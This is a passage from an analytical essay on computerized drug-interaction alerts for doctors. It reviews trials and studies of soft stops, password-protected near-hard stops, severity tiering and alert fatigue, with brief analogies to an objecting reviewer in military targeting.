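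Interruption has two separate effects. It makes the user notice the warning, and it puts a price on disagreeing with it. Noticing the warning gives the doctor information, but the price does not. The earlier threshold for heeding an alert, C ÷ (C + B), shows why this matters, with C as the cost of changing a sound order and B as the gain from changing a faulty one. If p is again the chance that the alert is right, and K is the trouble of overriding it, such as a telephone call, a doctor who takes that trouble into account will change the order when

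p > (C − K) ÷ (C + B).

When B is five times C and overriding takes no trouble (K is zero), the threshold is 16.7%. If K is half of C, the threshold falls to 8.3%. If K is any larger, the doctor will give in to an alert with an 8.3% chance of being right, which it made sense to ignore when K was zero. If K is greater than C, the doctor will give in even to an alert that is certainly wrong.

The call itself does not harm the patient, so the right threshold for the patient is still 16.7%. Making an alert harder to ignore leads doctors to heed more alerts, both true and false.

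### Asking for a reason

Strom and colleagues compared a passive alert with a soft stop by randomly assigning 1,963 clinicians to one or the other between August 2006 and December 2007. Both alerts warned against combining warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. The soft stop also prompted clinicians for a "reason for override", according to the trial registration listed by Syfrah (2009).

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert. Clinicians responded as desired to 114 of 464 soft stops (25%) and 154 of 560 passive alerts (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 22% higher with the soft stop, but the confidence interval ran from 31% lower to 116% higher. The trial therefore found no benefit from requiring a response, although it was too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

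The two alerts may also have differed less than their names suggest. The registration describes the passive alerts as message boxes. If clinicians had to close these boxes to continue, the trial mainly tested whether asking for a reason helps, and it is weaker evidence on whether a pop-up is better than a line of coloured text.

Asking for a reason might also make some doctors more careful without changing which drugs they order. A doctor who kept both drugs but added a clotting test because of the alert would count as a failure in this trial.

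### The near-hard stop in Philadelphia

Strom's group tested an alert that was much harder to override in the Philadelphia trial of warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, published in 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them junior doctors, to two groups. One group got the near-hard stop described earlier, which blocked the order before it went through and which most could lift only by telephoning the pharmacy. The other continued with the hospital's usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned clinicians after they had ordered the two drugs together.

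Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 near-hard stops (57.2%). In the comparison group, they did so for 20 of the 148 orders that would have set off an alert (13.5%). The alert cut the share who reordered the drug by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%, which is a large effect for a prescribing alert. Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians who got the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but 88% is the reduction in the odds.

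It also rests on few people. The 194 alerts came from 55 clinicians treating 52 patients, an average of nearly four alerts per patient. The researchers partly allowed for this by adjusting for repeated alerts to the same clinician.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed when the trial ended. Strom and Schinnar suggest that the alert may have begun to wear off. The clinicians who triggered these near-hard stops saw only three or four each in six months, so the number is unlikely to have overwhelmed them. They may have learned instead that the pharmacy would usually let the order through.

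### What the ten-minute measure counts

The researchers in this trial counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. For the comparison group, who saw no alert, the ten minutes began when one would have appeared. The researchers chose ten minutes because they thought a clinician would react to an alert within that time.

The measure probably favours the near-hard stop. If a pharmacist phoned 15 minutes after an order and persuaded the doctor to cancel it, the cancellation would not count. A doctor who reordered the drug 11 minutes after meeting the near-hard stop would still count as a success.

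The measure may understate how well the near-hard stop worked. HealthExec reports that clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the near-hard stops, and in 78 of those cases the drug was warfarin. But under the alert's instructions, doctors ordering warfarin could stop the antibiotic, and the software would then process the warfarin. The researchers would have counted a doctor who did this and then reentered the warfarin order as defying the alert, even though the doctor had followed its instructions.

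The measure's most serious weakness is that it counts every abandoned order as a good result, even if the patient needed the drug. It also doesn't track what happened to the patients. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that finding out how many patients the interaction injured would require reviewing the records of those who received both drugs.

### Four delayed treatments

Each month the researchers looked for treatment that the near-hard stop had probably or definitely disrupted, and they found the four cases mentioned earlier. One patient waited three days for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A critically ill patient did not get the same antibiotic, which was meant to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days.

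The university's ethics board then stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month before its planned end. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because the comparison group would not get an alert that the board was sure would work.

Accounts differ on whether the alert harmed anyone. Strom told The Wall Street Journal that it "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. But Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group, reported that none of the four patients was harmed, and Strom and Schinnar say the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The alert put these patients in danger but seems not to have injured them.

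The alert disrupted treatment for four of the 52 patients involved, or about one in 13. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of the 194 near-hard stops. At the comparison group's rate, they would have given it to about 26. Nobody knows how many cases of bleeding the roughly 85 extra responses prevented, if any.

The cases show that hard stops and ignored warnings fail in different ways. If a doctor wrongly dismisses a soft stop, a pharmacist or nurse may still question the order, but if a doctor wrongly gives in to a hard stop, there is no order left to question. A call to the pharmacy takes minutes, so it is more likely that the delays of one to three days happened because someone gave up, forgot to return to the order, or did not realise that it had failed. The software also counted these failures as successes because nobody reordered the drug within ten minutes.

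Blocks also encourage workarounds. A doctor in a hurry could have avoided the call by falsely claiming the exception for preventing pneumonia. Doctors used that exception for only seven alerts, so at most a few could have abused it, but a longer trial would have given them more time to discover this workaround.

The Philadelphia hospitals went back to relying on pharmacists' calls. Penn Medicine said about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some HIV patients. A hard stop with no exceptions would have blocked the justified prescriptions too.

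### A password from the pharmacist

Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo, Japan, made a near-hard stop routine. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. When a doctor orders two drugs whose official labelling warns against using them together, a box appears with the word "Contraindication!" and an explanation. To go ahead, the doctor has to contact a hospital pharmacist for a password, enter it and select a reason. The system generates a new random password every day, so doctors cannot reuse one from an earlier day.

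The researchers examined alerts from December 2011 to November 2012. The log contained 1,449, but many came from repeated attempts at the same order. Some doctors clicked "cancel" to close the warning, then discovered they had cancelled the prescription and had to enter it again. Others cancelled it deliberately, thought about it, and came back for a password. Counting each doctor's repeated attempts on the same day only once left 531 alerts. Counting each combination of doctor, patient and drug pair only once over the whole year left 170.

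Doctors cancelled 59 of these 170 orders and overrode the alert for the other 111 (65.3%), even though overriding required a call. That result cannot be due to careless clicking, and it suggests that many high override rates elsewhere also reflect real disagreement with the warnings.

Nasuhara and colleagues argue that these doctors knew about the danger when they went ahead. This seems right, but it is less clear that they had considered the danger carefully. The system recorded each password that a pharmacist issued but not the conversation, so the doctor may have discussed the risk or only asked for that day's password. Nearly all the doctors selected "others" as their reason, which the researchers thought might be a sign of negligence. Nobody judged whether the overrides were appropriate.

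Doctors responded differently to different drug pairs, which is some evidence that they thought about the alerts. For statins with fibrates, two types of drug that lower blood fats, they overrode 35 alerts and cancelled eight orders. They also cancelled four orders for the antifungal voriconazole with the sleeping drug triazolam. The researchers considered that pair high-risk, and it was not among those that doctors overrode more than five times.

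They also cancelled ten of 17 orders for albumin tannate, a diarrhoea drug, with an iron supplement, although the researchers rated this pair as low-risk. The threshold formula may explain this. If the patient loses little when the doctor drops one of the drugs, C is small, and the doctor may give in to a trivial warning because even a short call to argue is more trouble than the prescription seems worth.

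Nasuhara's team found no recorded incidents from the interactions in the patients who received the drugs after an override, some of whom they followed for up to 28 months. This is reassuring, but 111 cases are too few to show that the overrides were safe, because the true rate of incidents could still be as high as about 2.7%. Two of the studies in van der Sijs's review found adverse drug events at rates slightly below that, and overrides with those rates of harm could also have led to no incidents in 111 cases.

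The researchers still thought the password system useful, mainly because doctors cancelled about a third of the dangerous combinations, but they worried about the work it created. They suggested that once a doctor had overridden an alert, the system should temporarily switch it off for that patient and that pair of drugs.

### Reviews of interruptive alerts

Studies of single alerts may not be typical. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of interruptive medication prescribing alerts* (Page, Baysari and Westbrook, 2017) found 23 hospital studies from 2000 to early 2016 that compared an interruptive alert with a control group. Of the 32 alerts studied, 17 brought a statistically significant improvement in what doctors prescribed, 11 had no significant effect and two made prescribing worse. The 17 are 53% of the alerts, not 53% of the studies as the abstract states.

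Only two of the six interaction alerts improved prescribing. Two studies also measured patient outcomes, and neither found a significant improvement.

A later review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, is more encouraging. Prescribing improved in 58 of its 69 studies (84%). Much of this success comes from studies with weaker designs. Among before-and-after and similar studies of interruptive alerts, 88% found a benefit, compared with eight of 12 randomized trials (67%). One of those eight was the Philadelphia trial, which the review counted as a success because prescribing improved, even though an ethics board stopped it.

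The reviews also disagree about which alerts work best. Page and colleagues found benefits from five of six alerts about drugs unsuitable for a patient's condition, but from only one of six reminders to order something that should go with a drug, such as a blood test. The later review found benefits from four of eight alerts of the first type and three of four of the second. With so few studies of each type, neither ranking is reliable. In both reviews, no more than half of the studies of interaction alerts found a benefit, with five of ten doing so in the later review.

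Neither review can settle whether an alert has to interrupt clinicians to work. Page's team included only interruptive alerts. The later review found four studies of passive alerts, all with positive results, but none was a randomized trial. It says design principles favour interruptive alerts and that only these have support from randomized trials. That describes the research fairly, but the lack of randomized trials of passive alerts does not show that they fail.

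### More pop-ups in Stockholm

One of the largest recent trials of alerts in everyday practice, reported in October 2026, covered 65 primary care centres in Stockholm. It concerned chronic kidney disease, which doctors often miss because patients may not have had the right tests. The alerts reminded doctors about missing care, such as an overdue kidney test, and did not object to their orders. The trial is therefore only indirect evidence about critics, but it does show what happens when doctors get more pop-ups.

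*Study protocol of the ALMA-CKD trial* (Andersson-Emad, Thunholm and colleagues, 2024) describes software that checked a patient's record for gaps in care when a doctor opened it during a visit. The software displayed advice in a pop-up window, often with a button that ordered the test, entered the diagnosis or wrote the prescription. The pop-up was more intrusive than a line of text, but doctors could carry on without taking its advice.

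The comparison centres kept the existing version of the same software, which already had pop-ups, including reminders to test diabetic patients' urine for albumin (a protein) once a year. So the trial tested whether adding more kidney alerts to the existing system would improve care. It did not compare pop-ups with passive alerts or with no alerts.

*CKD Alerts Did Not Improve Primary Care Screening* (Créon, 2026) reports that the added alerts made no significant difference. About 37,000 patients were due for a creatinine test, a blood test of kidney function. In the centres with the new alerts, 62% had it within a year, compared with 65% in the others. For the urine test, it was 42% with the new alerts and 44% without. The researchers also found no clear improvement in repeat tests, diagnoses, treatment or referral to specialists.

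The team designed the trial to detect an increase of about 13 percentage points in testing, so it could have missed a small benefit. But both main results were slightly worse with the new alerts.

In a second interview, *CKD Alert Design May Limit Clinician Action* (2026), Créon, a doctor and doctoral student at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, called alert fatigue a plausible explanation. He also said an alert may appear when the doctor is busy with the problem that brought the patient in. That fits this software, which showed its advice when the record opened, before the doctor had dealt with anything else. A prescribing alert, by contrast, appears while the doctor is thinking about the drug.

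The team planned to use the number of doctors who disconnected from the software as an indirect sign of fatigue, but it was still analysing the usage data in October. Until it finishes, nobody can tell whether the doctors dismissed the alerts, agreed with them but ran out of time, or ordered tests that patients never took. Local habits clearly mattered, since the share of patients who had the creatinine test ranged from about 27% at one centre to 84% at another.

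Other recent kidney studies have had mixed results. A Chinese trial with 3,390 patients at 30 primary care centres also found that software advice improved neither doctors' behaviour nor patients' health, according to HealthDay's *Clinical decision support system does not improve CKD outcomes* (2026). Kidney specialists had trained doctors in both groups, which may have left less room for the software to help. But Halpern's *How Lab-Based Risk Flags Help Overcome Clinical Inertia in CKD* (2026) reports that doctors increased recommended treatment after a project flagged roughly three in ten patients as high risk. The project also tested sending doctors quarterly feedback on their work, so the flags may not explain the whole increase.

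### Does a critic have to interrupt?

A warning is useless if nobody sees it, as people who favour interruption argue, and a doctor absorbed in a prescription can easily miss a line of text beside it. But this justifies only enough interruption to make the doctor notice the warning. In the trial with painkillers, asking for a reason as well brought no measurable gain.

Passive alerts can also get a response, as the depression alert in Los Angeles did before other reminders multiplied. Doctors in Seoul could ignore their in-line messages without a click, yet their override rate was slightly lower than at Hokkaido, which used passwords. An alert that is easy to ignore therefore need not have an unusually high override rate, though the comparison is not evidence that passive alerts work better, because the two hospitals warned about different things.

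The opposing argument is that people learn to dismiss alerts through practice in clicking away needless pop-ups that interrupt them. This is plausible, and the fading effect in Philadelphia and the disappointing result in Stockholm are both consistent with it, but neither trial tested it. The Los Angeles study did not separate reminders that interrupted from those that did not. The doctors in Bryant's study dismissed nearly all their drug alerts even though they saw only one or two a day and so had very little practice.

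Doctors probably learn to dismiss alerts more because the alerts are often wrong than because they interrupt. Interruption makes the problem worse because doctors have to respond to every false alarm, whereas they can skip a false passive alert with almost no effort. An interruptive alert therefore has to be right more often than a passive one to be worth using.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same warning as a passive alert to some doctors and as a soft stop to others, then measure how both groups responded to other alerts over the following months. The painkiller trial came closest and lasted more than 16 months, but its main result covered only responses to the warfarin alert, so it could not show whether the soft stop had made doctors less attentive to other alerts.

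There is stronger evidence that near-hard stops change behaviour, but they also have to meet a higher standard. The Philadelphia alert covered a combination that Strom called one of the very few drug interactions that "have been shown to matter", and it still blocked treatment that patients needed. One study, in a review of hard stops described by TechTarget, linked doctors' acceptance of the stops to how rarely they appeared. Hospitals therefore have reason to reserve them for the gravest dangers and to have someone check each day what happened to the blocked orders. The same would apply to a targeting critic with the power to hold up a nomination, because an officer who gave in to a mistaken objection might leave no record that anyone would think to review.

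## Sorting alerts by severity

A hospital that reserves hard stops for the most serious dangers must first rank the dangers. Tiering means sorting alerts by severity and showing each level differently, and Phansalkar and colleagues call it one of the most important ways to reduce overrides. In the best-known results, most of the impressive effect on the most serious alerts seems to come from blocking the orders. Doctors who could still go ahead usually did, whatever the alert's severity.

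### Ranking, displaying and muting

Tiering means ranking the hazards, displaying the ranks differently, and muting or removing the lowest-ranked alerts. A hospital can do one of these well and another badly. For example, it might rank its alerts sensibly but show them all in identical boxes, or use a striking red box for trivial warnings.

In 2001, Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, introduced a design with all three parts. In *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level*, Paterno (2006) examined a year of the group's interaction alerts at 31 primary care practices.

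| Level | Example | What the clinician had to do | Alerts in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sildenafil (Viagra) with a nitrate, a type of heart drug | Stop one of the drugs | 73 |
| 2 | Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Stop one of the drugs or give a reason | 3,770 |
| 3 | Warfarin with levofloxacin, another antibiotic | Nothing | 12,760 |

More than three-quarters of the alerts were therefore passive. Under the group's older design, clinicians would have had to respond to every one of them, including 123 about a cholesterol drug and an antifungal shampoo.

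Clinicians accepted 46% of Level 2 alerts by removing one of the two drugs. They accepted 93 of 208 alerts about combining warfarin with double-strength trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

*Improving acceptance of computerized prescribing alerts in ambulatory care* (Shah, Seger and colleagues, 2006) had reported a higher acceptance rate in Boston-area practices. Only 29% of the 18,115 alerts interrupted clinicians, who accepted 67% of those. But Shah's team counted several types of alert, while Paterno counted only interaction alerts. Neither study compared the practices with others that had no tiers, so the results cannot show that tiering raised acceptance.

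### Two Boston hospitals

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) reports that comparison at two of the group's teaching hospitals, which used the same interaction-checking service. Massachusetts General sorted its alerts into tiers by severity, while Brigham and Women's still interrupted doctors for every interaction and made them type a reason to override. The researchers examined 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

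| Severity | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The top tier's 100% acceptance rate was inevitable because its alerts were hard stops. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a talk about the study, labels the two figures "hard stop" and "not a hard stop". Acceptance would have been 100% even if the doctors had thought every alert mistaken, so the figure confirms that the block worked but can't show whether the ranking persuaded anyone.

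The results from Brigham and Women's better show how much severity matters by itself. Doctors there could override any interaction alert, yet they accepted the most severe ones more than three times as often as the moderate ones. They evidently recognised some serious dangers without a special display, but they still overrode about two-thirds of the most severe alerts.

The moderately severe alerts are the fairer test of tiering, since doctors at both hospitals could override them. Doctors accepted these alerts nearly three times as often at the hospital with tiers. According to the slide, they may have had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. If that is right, the benefit came from not interrupting doctors with the lowest-tier alerts, and a hospital might get the same benefit without changing how the other alerts look.

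The hospitals also had different doctors, patients and ordering software, any of which could explain some of the gap. The way the software recorded acceptance could also explain some of it. In the tiered design that Paterno described, "will D/C [discontinue] pre-existing drug" appeared on the list of reasons for overriding, but the software counted it as acceptance. Clinicians in the primary care practices chose it 254 times.

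Brigham and Women's later adopted tiers too. *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018) examined its alerts from 2012, after the change, for 15 types of interaction that an expert panel had ranked as high priority. Where the software allowed an override, doctors overrode 80.2% of these alerts. They therefore accepted about 20%, compared with 10% of moderate alerts before tiering and 29% at Massachusetts General. The comparison is rough because the drug pairs differ.

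### Severity or enforcement in Shanghai

A much larger recent study has the same difficulty. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined all outpatient and emergency prescriptions issued in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software flagged 123,914 of about 2.6 million prescriptions. If the hospital did not issue a flagged prescription, the researchers counted that as a success and called it an interception.

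| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or record a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The share rises steeply with the level, but the software also required more of the doctor at higher levels. Tang and colleagues left out the level "to avoid tautology" when they modelled which prescriptions the system intercepted. A rule that stops doctors from issuing a prescription will naturally be associated with unissued prescriptions.

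Enforcement may not explain the whole gradient. In the Seoul study, doctors could also ignore the alerts without a click, but they cancelled or changed the order after about 38% of them. The rate below 1% in Shanghai suggests that the reminders there also concerned problems that doctors thought unimportant or could not easily fix. The system intercepted 67.8% of prescriptions with a wrong dose or frequency but only 1.7% of those with a drug that did not suit the recorded diagnosis. A doctor can correct a dose in seconds, but changing the drug means rethinking the treatment.

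One nasal spray, mometasone, also accounted for 15,113 of the year's 40,877 interceptions, or 37%. In April 2024 the hospital's pharmacists revised the spray's dose limits for children, and flagged prescriptions for it jumped from a few a month to 3,022 in May. Without the spray, the overall interception rate would have been about 24% instead of 33%. A rule that catches a common, easily corrected mistake can therefore make a whole system look more persuasive.

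The interception rate can also leave out successes, because 15,410 flagged prescriptions that doctors revised still counted as issued. The study did not test whether each flagged prescription was faulty, so a high rate could include sound prescriptions that doctors abandoned.

The Shanghai system also let pharmacists review doctors' decisions to reject warnings. When a doctor gave a reason for rejecting one while a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object before the prescription went through. Pharmacists objected to 220 prescriptions. Doctors accepted the objection in 160 of those cases, although they had already rejected the software's warning about the same prescription and could have given another reason and gone ahead.

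### Top-ranked alerts that doctors could override

To find out whether severity itself influences doctors, researchers need alerts of different severity levels that doctors are equally free to override. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (Isaac and colleagues, 2009) compared severity levels using 233,537 alerts shown to 2,872 clinicians in three American states who used the same electronic prescribing system. Clinicians accepted 10.4% of high-severity interaction alerts, 7.3% of moderate ones and 7.1% of low-severity ones.

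Acceptance rates for high- and low-severity alerts differed by only 3.3 percentage points, but within the high-severity group they ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the types of drug involved. Clinicians were apparently making distinctions that the ranking did not capture. The top rank also included 61.6% of all alerts, so it could not help doctors pick out the exceptional ones.

The earlier threshold formula helps explain why clinicians may not be persuaded by a severe warning. A severity rank indicates how bad the harm could be, which affects B, the gain from changing a faulty order, but not p, the chance that the alert is right about this patient. A severe warning that is almost never right may deserve less attention than a moderate one that is often right. The same would be true of a targeting critic's objections if they were ranked only by how many civilians might die.

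Even in a carefully chosen top tier, p can be low, as it was at University Hospitals Leuven, a large teaching hospital in Belgium. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital sorted its alerts. A working group of doctors and pharmacists reviewed the most serious categories in a commercial database and assigned each interaction to one of three groups. To override an alert in the "very severe" group, a doctor had to type a reason and confirm it with a password.

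Doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts over two years. Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in 453, or 3.2%. For the rest, they judged that the drug interaction did not matter or that the doctor had a good reason to go ahead.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how many of the very severe alerts warranted a change. Doctors accepted 11.8% of the alerts, and the limit assumes they were right every time. If the overrides that pharmacists did not review resembled the ones they did, another 2.8% of the alerts needed a change that the doctor had not made. The total is just under 15%, or about one alert in seven.

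The hospital's ranking of the dangers was reasonable. Half of the alerts warned that a patient might receive two drugs against blood clots at once, which can cause serious bleeding. But the software flagged interacting prescriptions within seven days of the new one, even if the patient never took the drugs together. Doctors were usually switching from one drug to the other. Among 8,159 reviewed overrides of this kind, pharmacists found only 88 in which the patient was due to receive both drugs at once, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in all 88.

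Across all types of very severe interaction, doctors accepted 79.2% of the pharmacists' recommendations, even though they had just typed a reason for dismissing the software's warning. As in Shanghai, doctors were much more likely to be persuaded by a second objection from a person than by the first from the software. The pharmacists also objected far less often, and they had read the patient's record and the doctor's reason. Their work took half of one full-time post.

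A top tier can consist mostly of justified alerts. In *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020) studied an academic health centre that had recently changed its software. After the change, clinicians could override the most severe alerts, which had previously been hard stops, and they did so 87% of the time. The reviewers considered only one of 193 overrides (0.5%) appropriate.

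Doctors in Leuven and at this health centre overrode almost the same share of their most severe alerts. In Leuven, pharmacists saw no need to intervene after nearly 97% of the overrides they reviewed, while reviewers at the other centre judged almost all of the overrides inappropriate. Some of this difference must come from the reviewers' standards. If experts have decided that nobody should ever combine two drugs, hardly any reason for doing so will satisfy them. But Edrees's team found that, among patients who received the drugs, adverse drug events followed inappropriate overrides more often than appropriate ones, so the reviewers' concern had some basis in actual harm.

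Put side by side, the top tiers differ mainly in whether doctors could go ahead.

| Top-ranked alerts | What the doctor had to do to go ahead | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | Nothing would work | 0% |
| Shanghai | Revise the prescription | 3% |
| Brigham and Women's, before tiering | Type a reason | 66% |
| Edrees and colleagues | Override the alert | 87% |
| Leuven | Type a reason and confirm with a password | 88% |
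| Isaac and colleagues | Override the alert | 90% |

The hospitals included different drugs in their top tiers, so small differences between the rows mean little. The large gap between the second and third rows strongly suggests that enforcement matters more than rank. The Philadelphia trial showed that enforcement also stops orders that patients need.

### Why rankings disagree

The severity rankings that hospitals buy differ greatly between suppliers. Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through three databases. Each prescription included at least one anti-clotting drug. Two of the databases, Micromedex and Lexicomp, are subscription services for professionals, and the third, Drugs.com, is a free website.

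Micromedex, Drugs.com and Lexicomp together identified 1,143 interacting drug pairs, but 799 (69.9%) appeared in only one database. Only 107 pairs appeared in all three, and 39 of those had the same severity rating in each. For the anti-clotting drug apixaban taken with the painkiller diclofenac, Micromedex rated the danger major, Drugs.com moderate and Lexicomp minor.

These disagreements would greatly change how often doctors are interrupted. If a hospital interrupted them only for interactions rated "major", these 130 prescriptions would produce 343 interruptions with Micromedex, 114 with Drugs.com and 64 with Lexicomp. A manager who switched from Micromedex to Lexicomp might report that tiering had removed four-fifths of the interruptions, even though the patients and prescriptions were the same.

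Shareef's team had to convert the three databases' severity terms to one scale, which may have created some of the disagreement. The conversion cannot explain why most pairs were missing from two of the databases.

Hospitals also disagree, even about interactions that experts consider severe. Cornu and colleagues compared five ordering systems in Boston, Birmingham, Brussels and Seoul. Combining the heart drug amiodarone with the malaria drug chloroquine triggered a hard stop in Birmingham and an interruptive alert in Boston. The Brussels database put the pair in the fifth of its six levels, which called only for precautionary monitoring, and the Seoul system did not include the pair.

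Rankings also change over time. In Boston's outpatient system, the warning against combining the cholesterol drug simvastatin with the antifungal ketoconazole went from a passive alert to a hard stop between 2009 and 2011. A doctor who had learned to disregard the warning before the change would have been following the hospital's own ranking.

Some of this disagreement comes from thin evidence. Cornu and colleagues suggest that support for an interaction is often theoretical or limited to reports of individual patients. Paterno found, for example, that one reference service listed no interaction between the painkiller tramadol and the muscle relaxant cyclobenzaprine, while another rated it "major" because of a risk of seizures. Partners HealthCare put it in Level 2. In 27 overrides of this alert, clinicians said they would adjust the dose as recommended, although the alert recommended no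 dose.

Severity also depends on the patient, a harder problem that better evidence would not solve. The experts consulted by Phansalkar and colleagues agreed that severity ratings should weigh the risk of giving two drugs together against the benefit, but database companies rate only a generic case. Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole may be dangerous in the generic case, even though some patients need both drugs.

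One expert added that severity should be higher when doctors have an easy alternative, since there is less reason to accept the risk. In the threshold formula, this expert wanted the rank to reflect C, the loss from changing a sound order, as well as B. That would make the rank more useful to a doctor, but the rank would then depend on which other drugs the hospital stocks and the patient can take.

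Paterno pointed out that inpatients are easier to monitor than clinic patients, so the same interaction might belong in a different tier in each setting. Researchers have not agreed on how many tiers there should be. The US Department of Veterans Affairs used two, "critical" and "significant", while the commercial database in Leuven used eight.

### Switching off the middle tier

Removing low-ranked alerts is simpler than designing a new display, and Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore tried it without changing the display. Its software showed interaction, allergy and duplicate alerts in the same font and colour, and doctors had to click for details to see how severe an interaction was. The hospital had never shown mild interactions, and in January 2014 it also stopped showing "intermediate" ones, leaving only the "severe" ones.

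*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight et al., 2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Because an order could trigger several alerts, the researchers looked separately at orders with only one, where they could tell which alert the doctor had accepted.

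| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |
| Duplicate | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors may not have changed their behaviour. Suppose that 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe and that doctors accepted 175 of them, as they did later. The other 14,756 alerts would then account for the remaining 223 acceptances, a rate of 1.5%. Removing those alerts would raise the overall rate even if doctors paid no more attention to the severe ones.

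Knight and colleagues could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts may not have risen. The number of accepted interaction alerts fell by more than half. Some of the alerts that clinicians would previously have accepted might have prevented harm, but the researchers did not measure patient outcomes.

The hospital removed about three-quarters of the interaction alerts partly in the hope that doctors would pay more attention to other types of alert. Acceptance of duplicate alerts did not change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell, although the removal should have helped if overload was the main problem. Doctors still received many duplicate alerts and overrode more than nine in ten of them, so they had little reason to start trusting the alert box.

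### Making an alert passive or removing it

Experts agree more readily that an alert need not interrupt clinicians than that it should be removed. Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2013), in *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue*, convened a panel of specialists in medicine, pharmacy and computing, some of whom worked for database and software companies. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive*, the researchers started with 158,794 alerts from six months at one academic medical centre and asked the panel about the 49 most frequent types.

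The panel decided that 33 of these could safely become passive. They included iron tablets with thyroid hormones and the vitamin niacin with statins. The 33 together made up 36% of the interaction alerts at the centre, so the change would have spared its staff about 57,000 interruptions in six months.

Other hospitals may gain much less from the list. Cornu and colleagues looked for these 33 interactions in their five systems. The systems in Birmingham, Brussels and Seoul showed alerts for none of them, and Boston's two systems covered three, almost always with passive alerts. The Brussels database contained 24 of the 33, which would have produced 53,437 alerts if the hospital had switched them on. Cornu's team still advised against turning such warnings off completely, because doctors should be able to see a passive alert or look the interaction up.

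The Brussels case also shows how a cut-off can remove serious warnings when the ranking is doubtful. The hospital showed alerts only for the top two of its database's six levels, and only where published reports supported the interaction. It showed no alert for tricyclic antidepressants combined with MAO inhibitors, an older type of antidepressant, because the database placed that combination in the third level. Boston treated the same combination as a hard stop. Over three years, doctors in Brussels saw 215 alerts for the 15 high-priority types of interaction, while the full database would have produced 3,648.

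In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked clinicians at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam about the more drastic option of removing alerts altogether. They selected the 24 drug-interaction alerts that doctors there overrode most often, which accounted for 72% of all interaction overrides in a month. They showed the full text of each to 18 doctors and six pharmacists and asked whether the hospital could safely turn it off for everyone.

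Most of the 24 clinicians wanted to switch off some alerts, but no more than 13 agreed on any one of them. They were more likely to recommend removing alerts that doctors often overrode, so a high override rate did indicate which alerts annoyed them.

Their reasons show why that is a poor basis for removing an alert. Some said an alert was already well known, which may be true among heart specialists but not among surgeons or newly qualified doctors. Others said staff already monitored the effects of the drug combination, but monitoring routines varied across the hospital, so an alert that is unnecessary on one ward may be the only safeguard on another.

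Getting 24 people to agree is difficult, and the later panel on which van der Sijs worked had an easier question, because a specialist can skip a passive alert with almost no effort and a newcomer can still read it. The Rotterdam clinicians had to choose between keeping an interruption for everyone and hiding the warning from everyone. Van der Sijs's team suggested looking for options in between, such as showing an alert only to certain specialties, or making it passive as long as the patient's drug levels were being measured and stayed within safe limits.

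The Leuven doctors were just as divided about their most frequent very severe alert, the one for two anti-clotting drugs. In a survey that about one in ten of the hospital's doctors answered, 56 named it among the least useful alerts and 53 among the most useful. Surgeons made up 12.5% of the 56 and 30.2% of the 53.

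## Firing fewer and more accurate alerts

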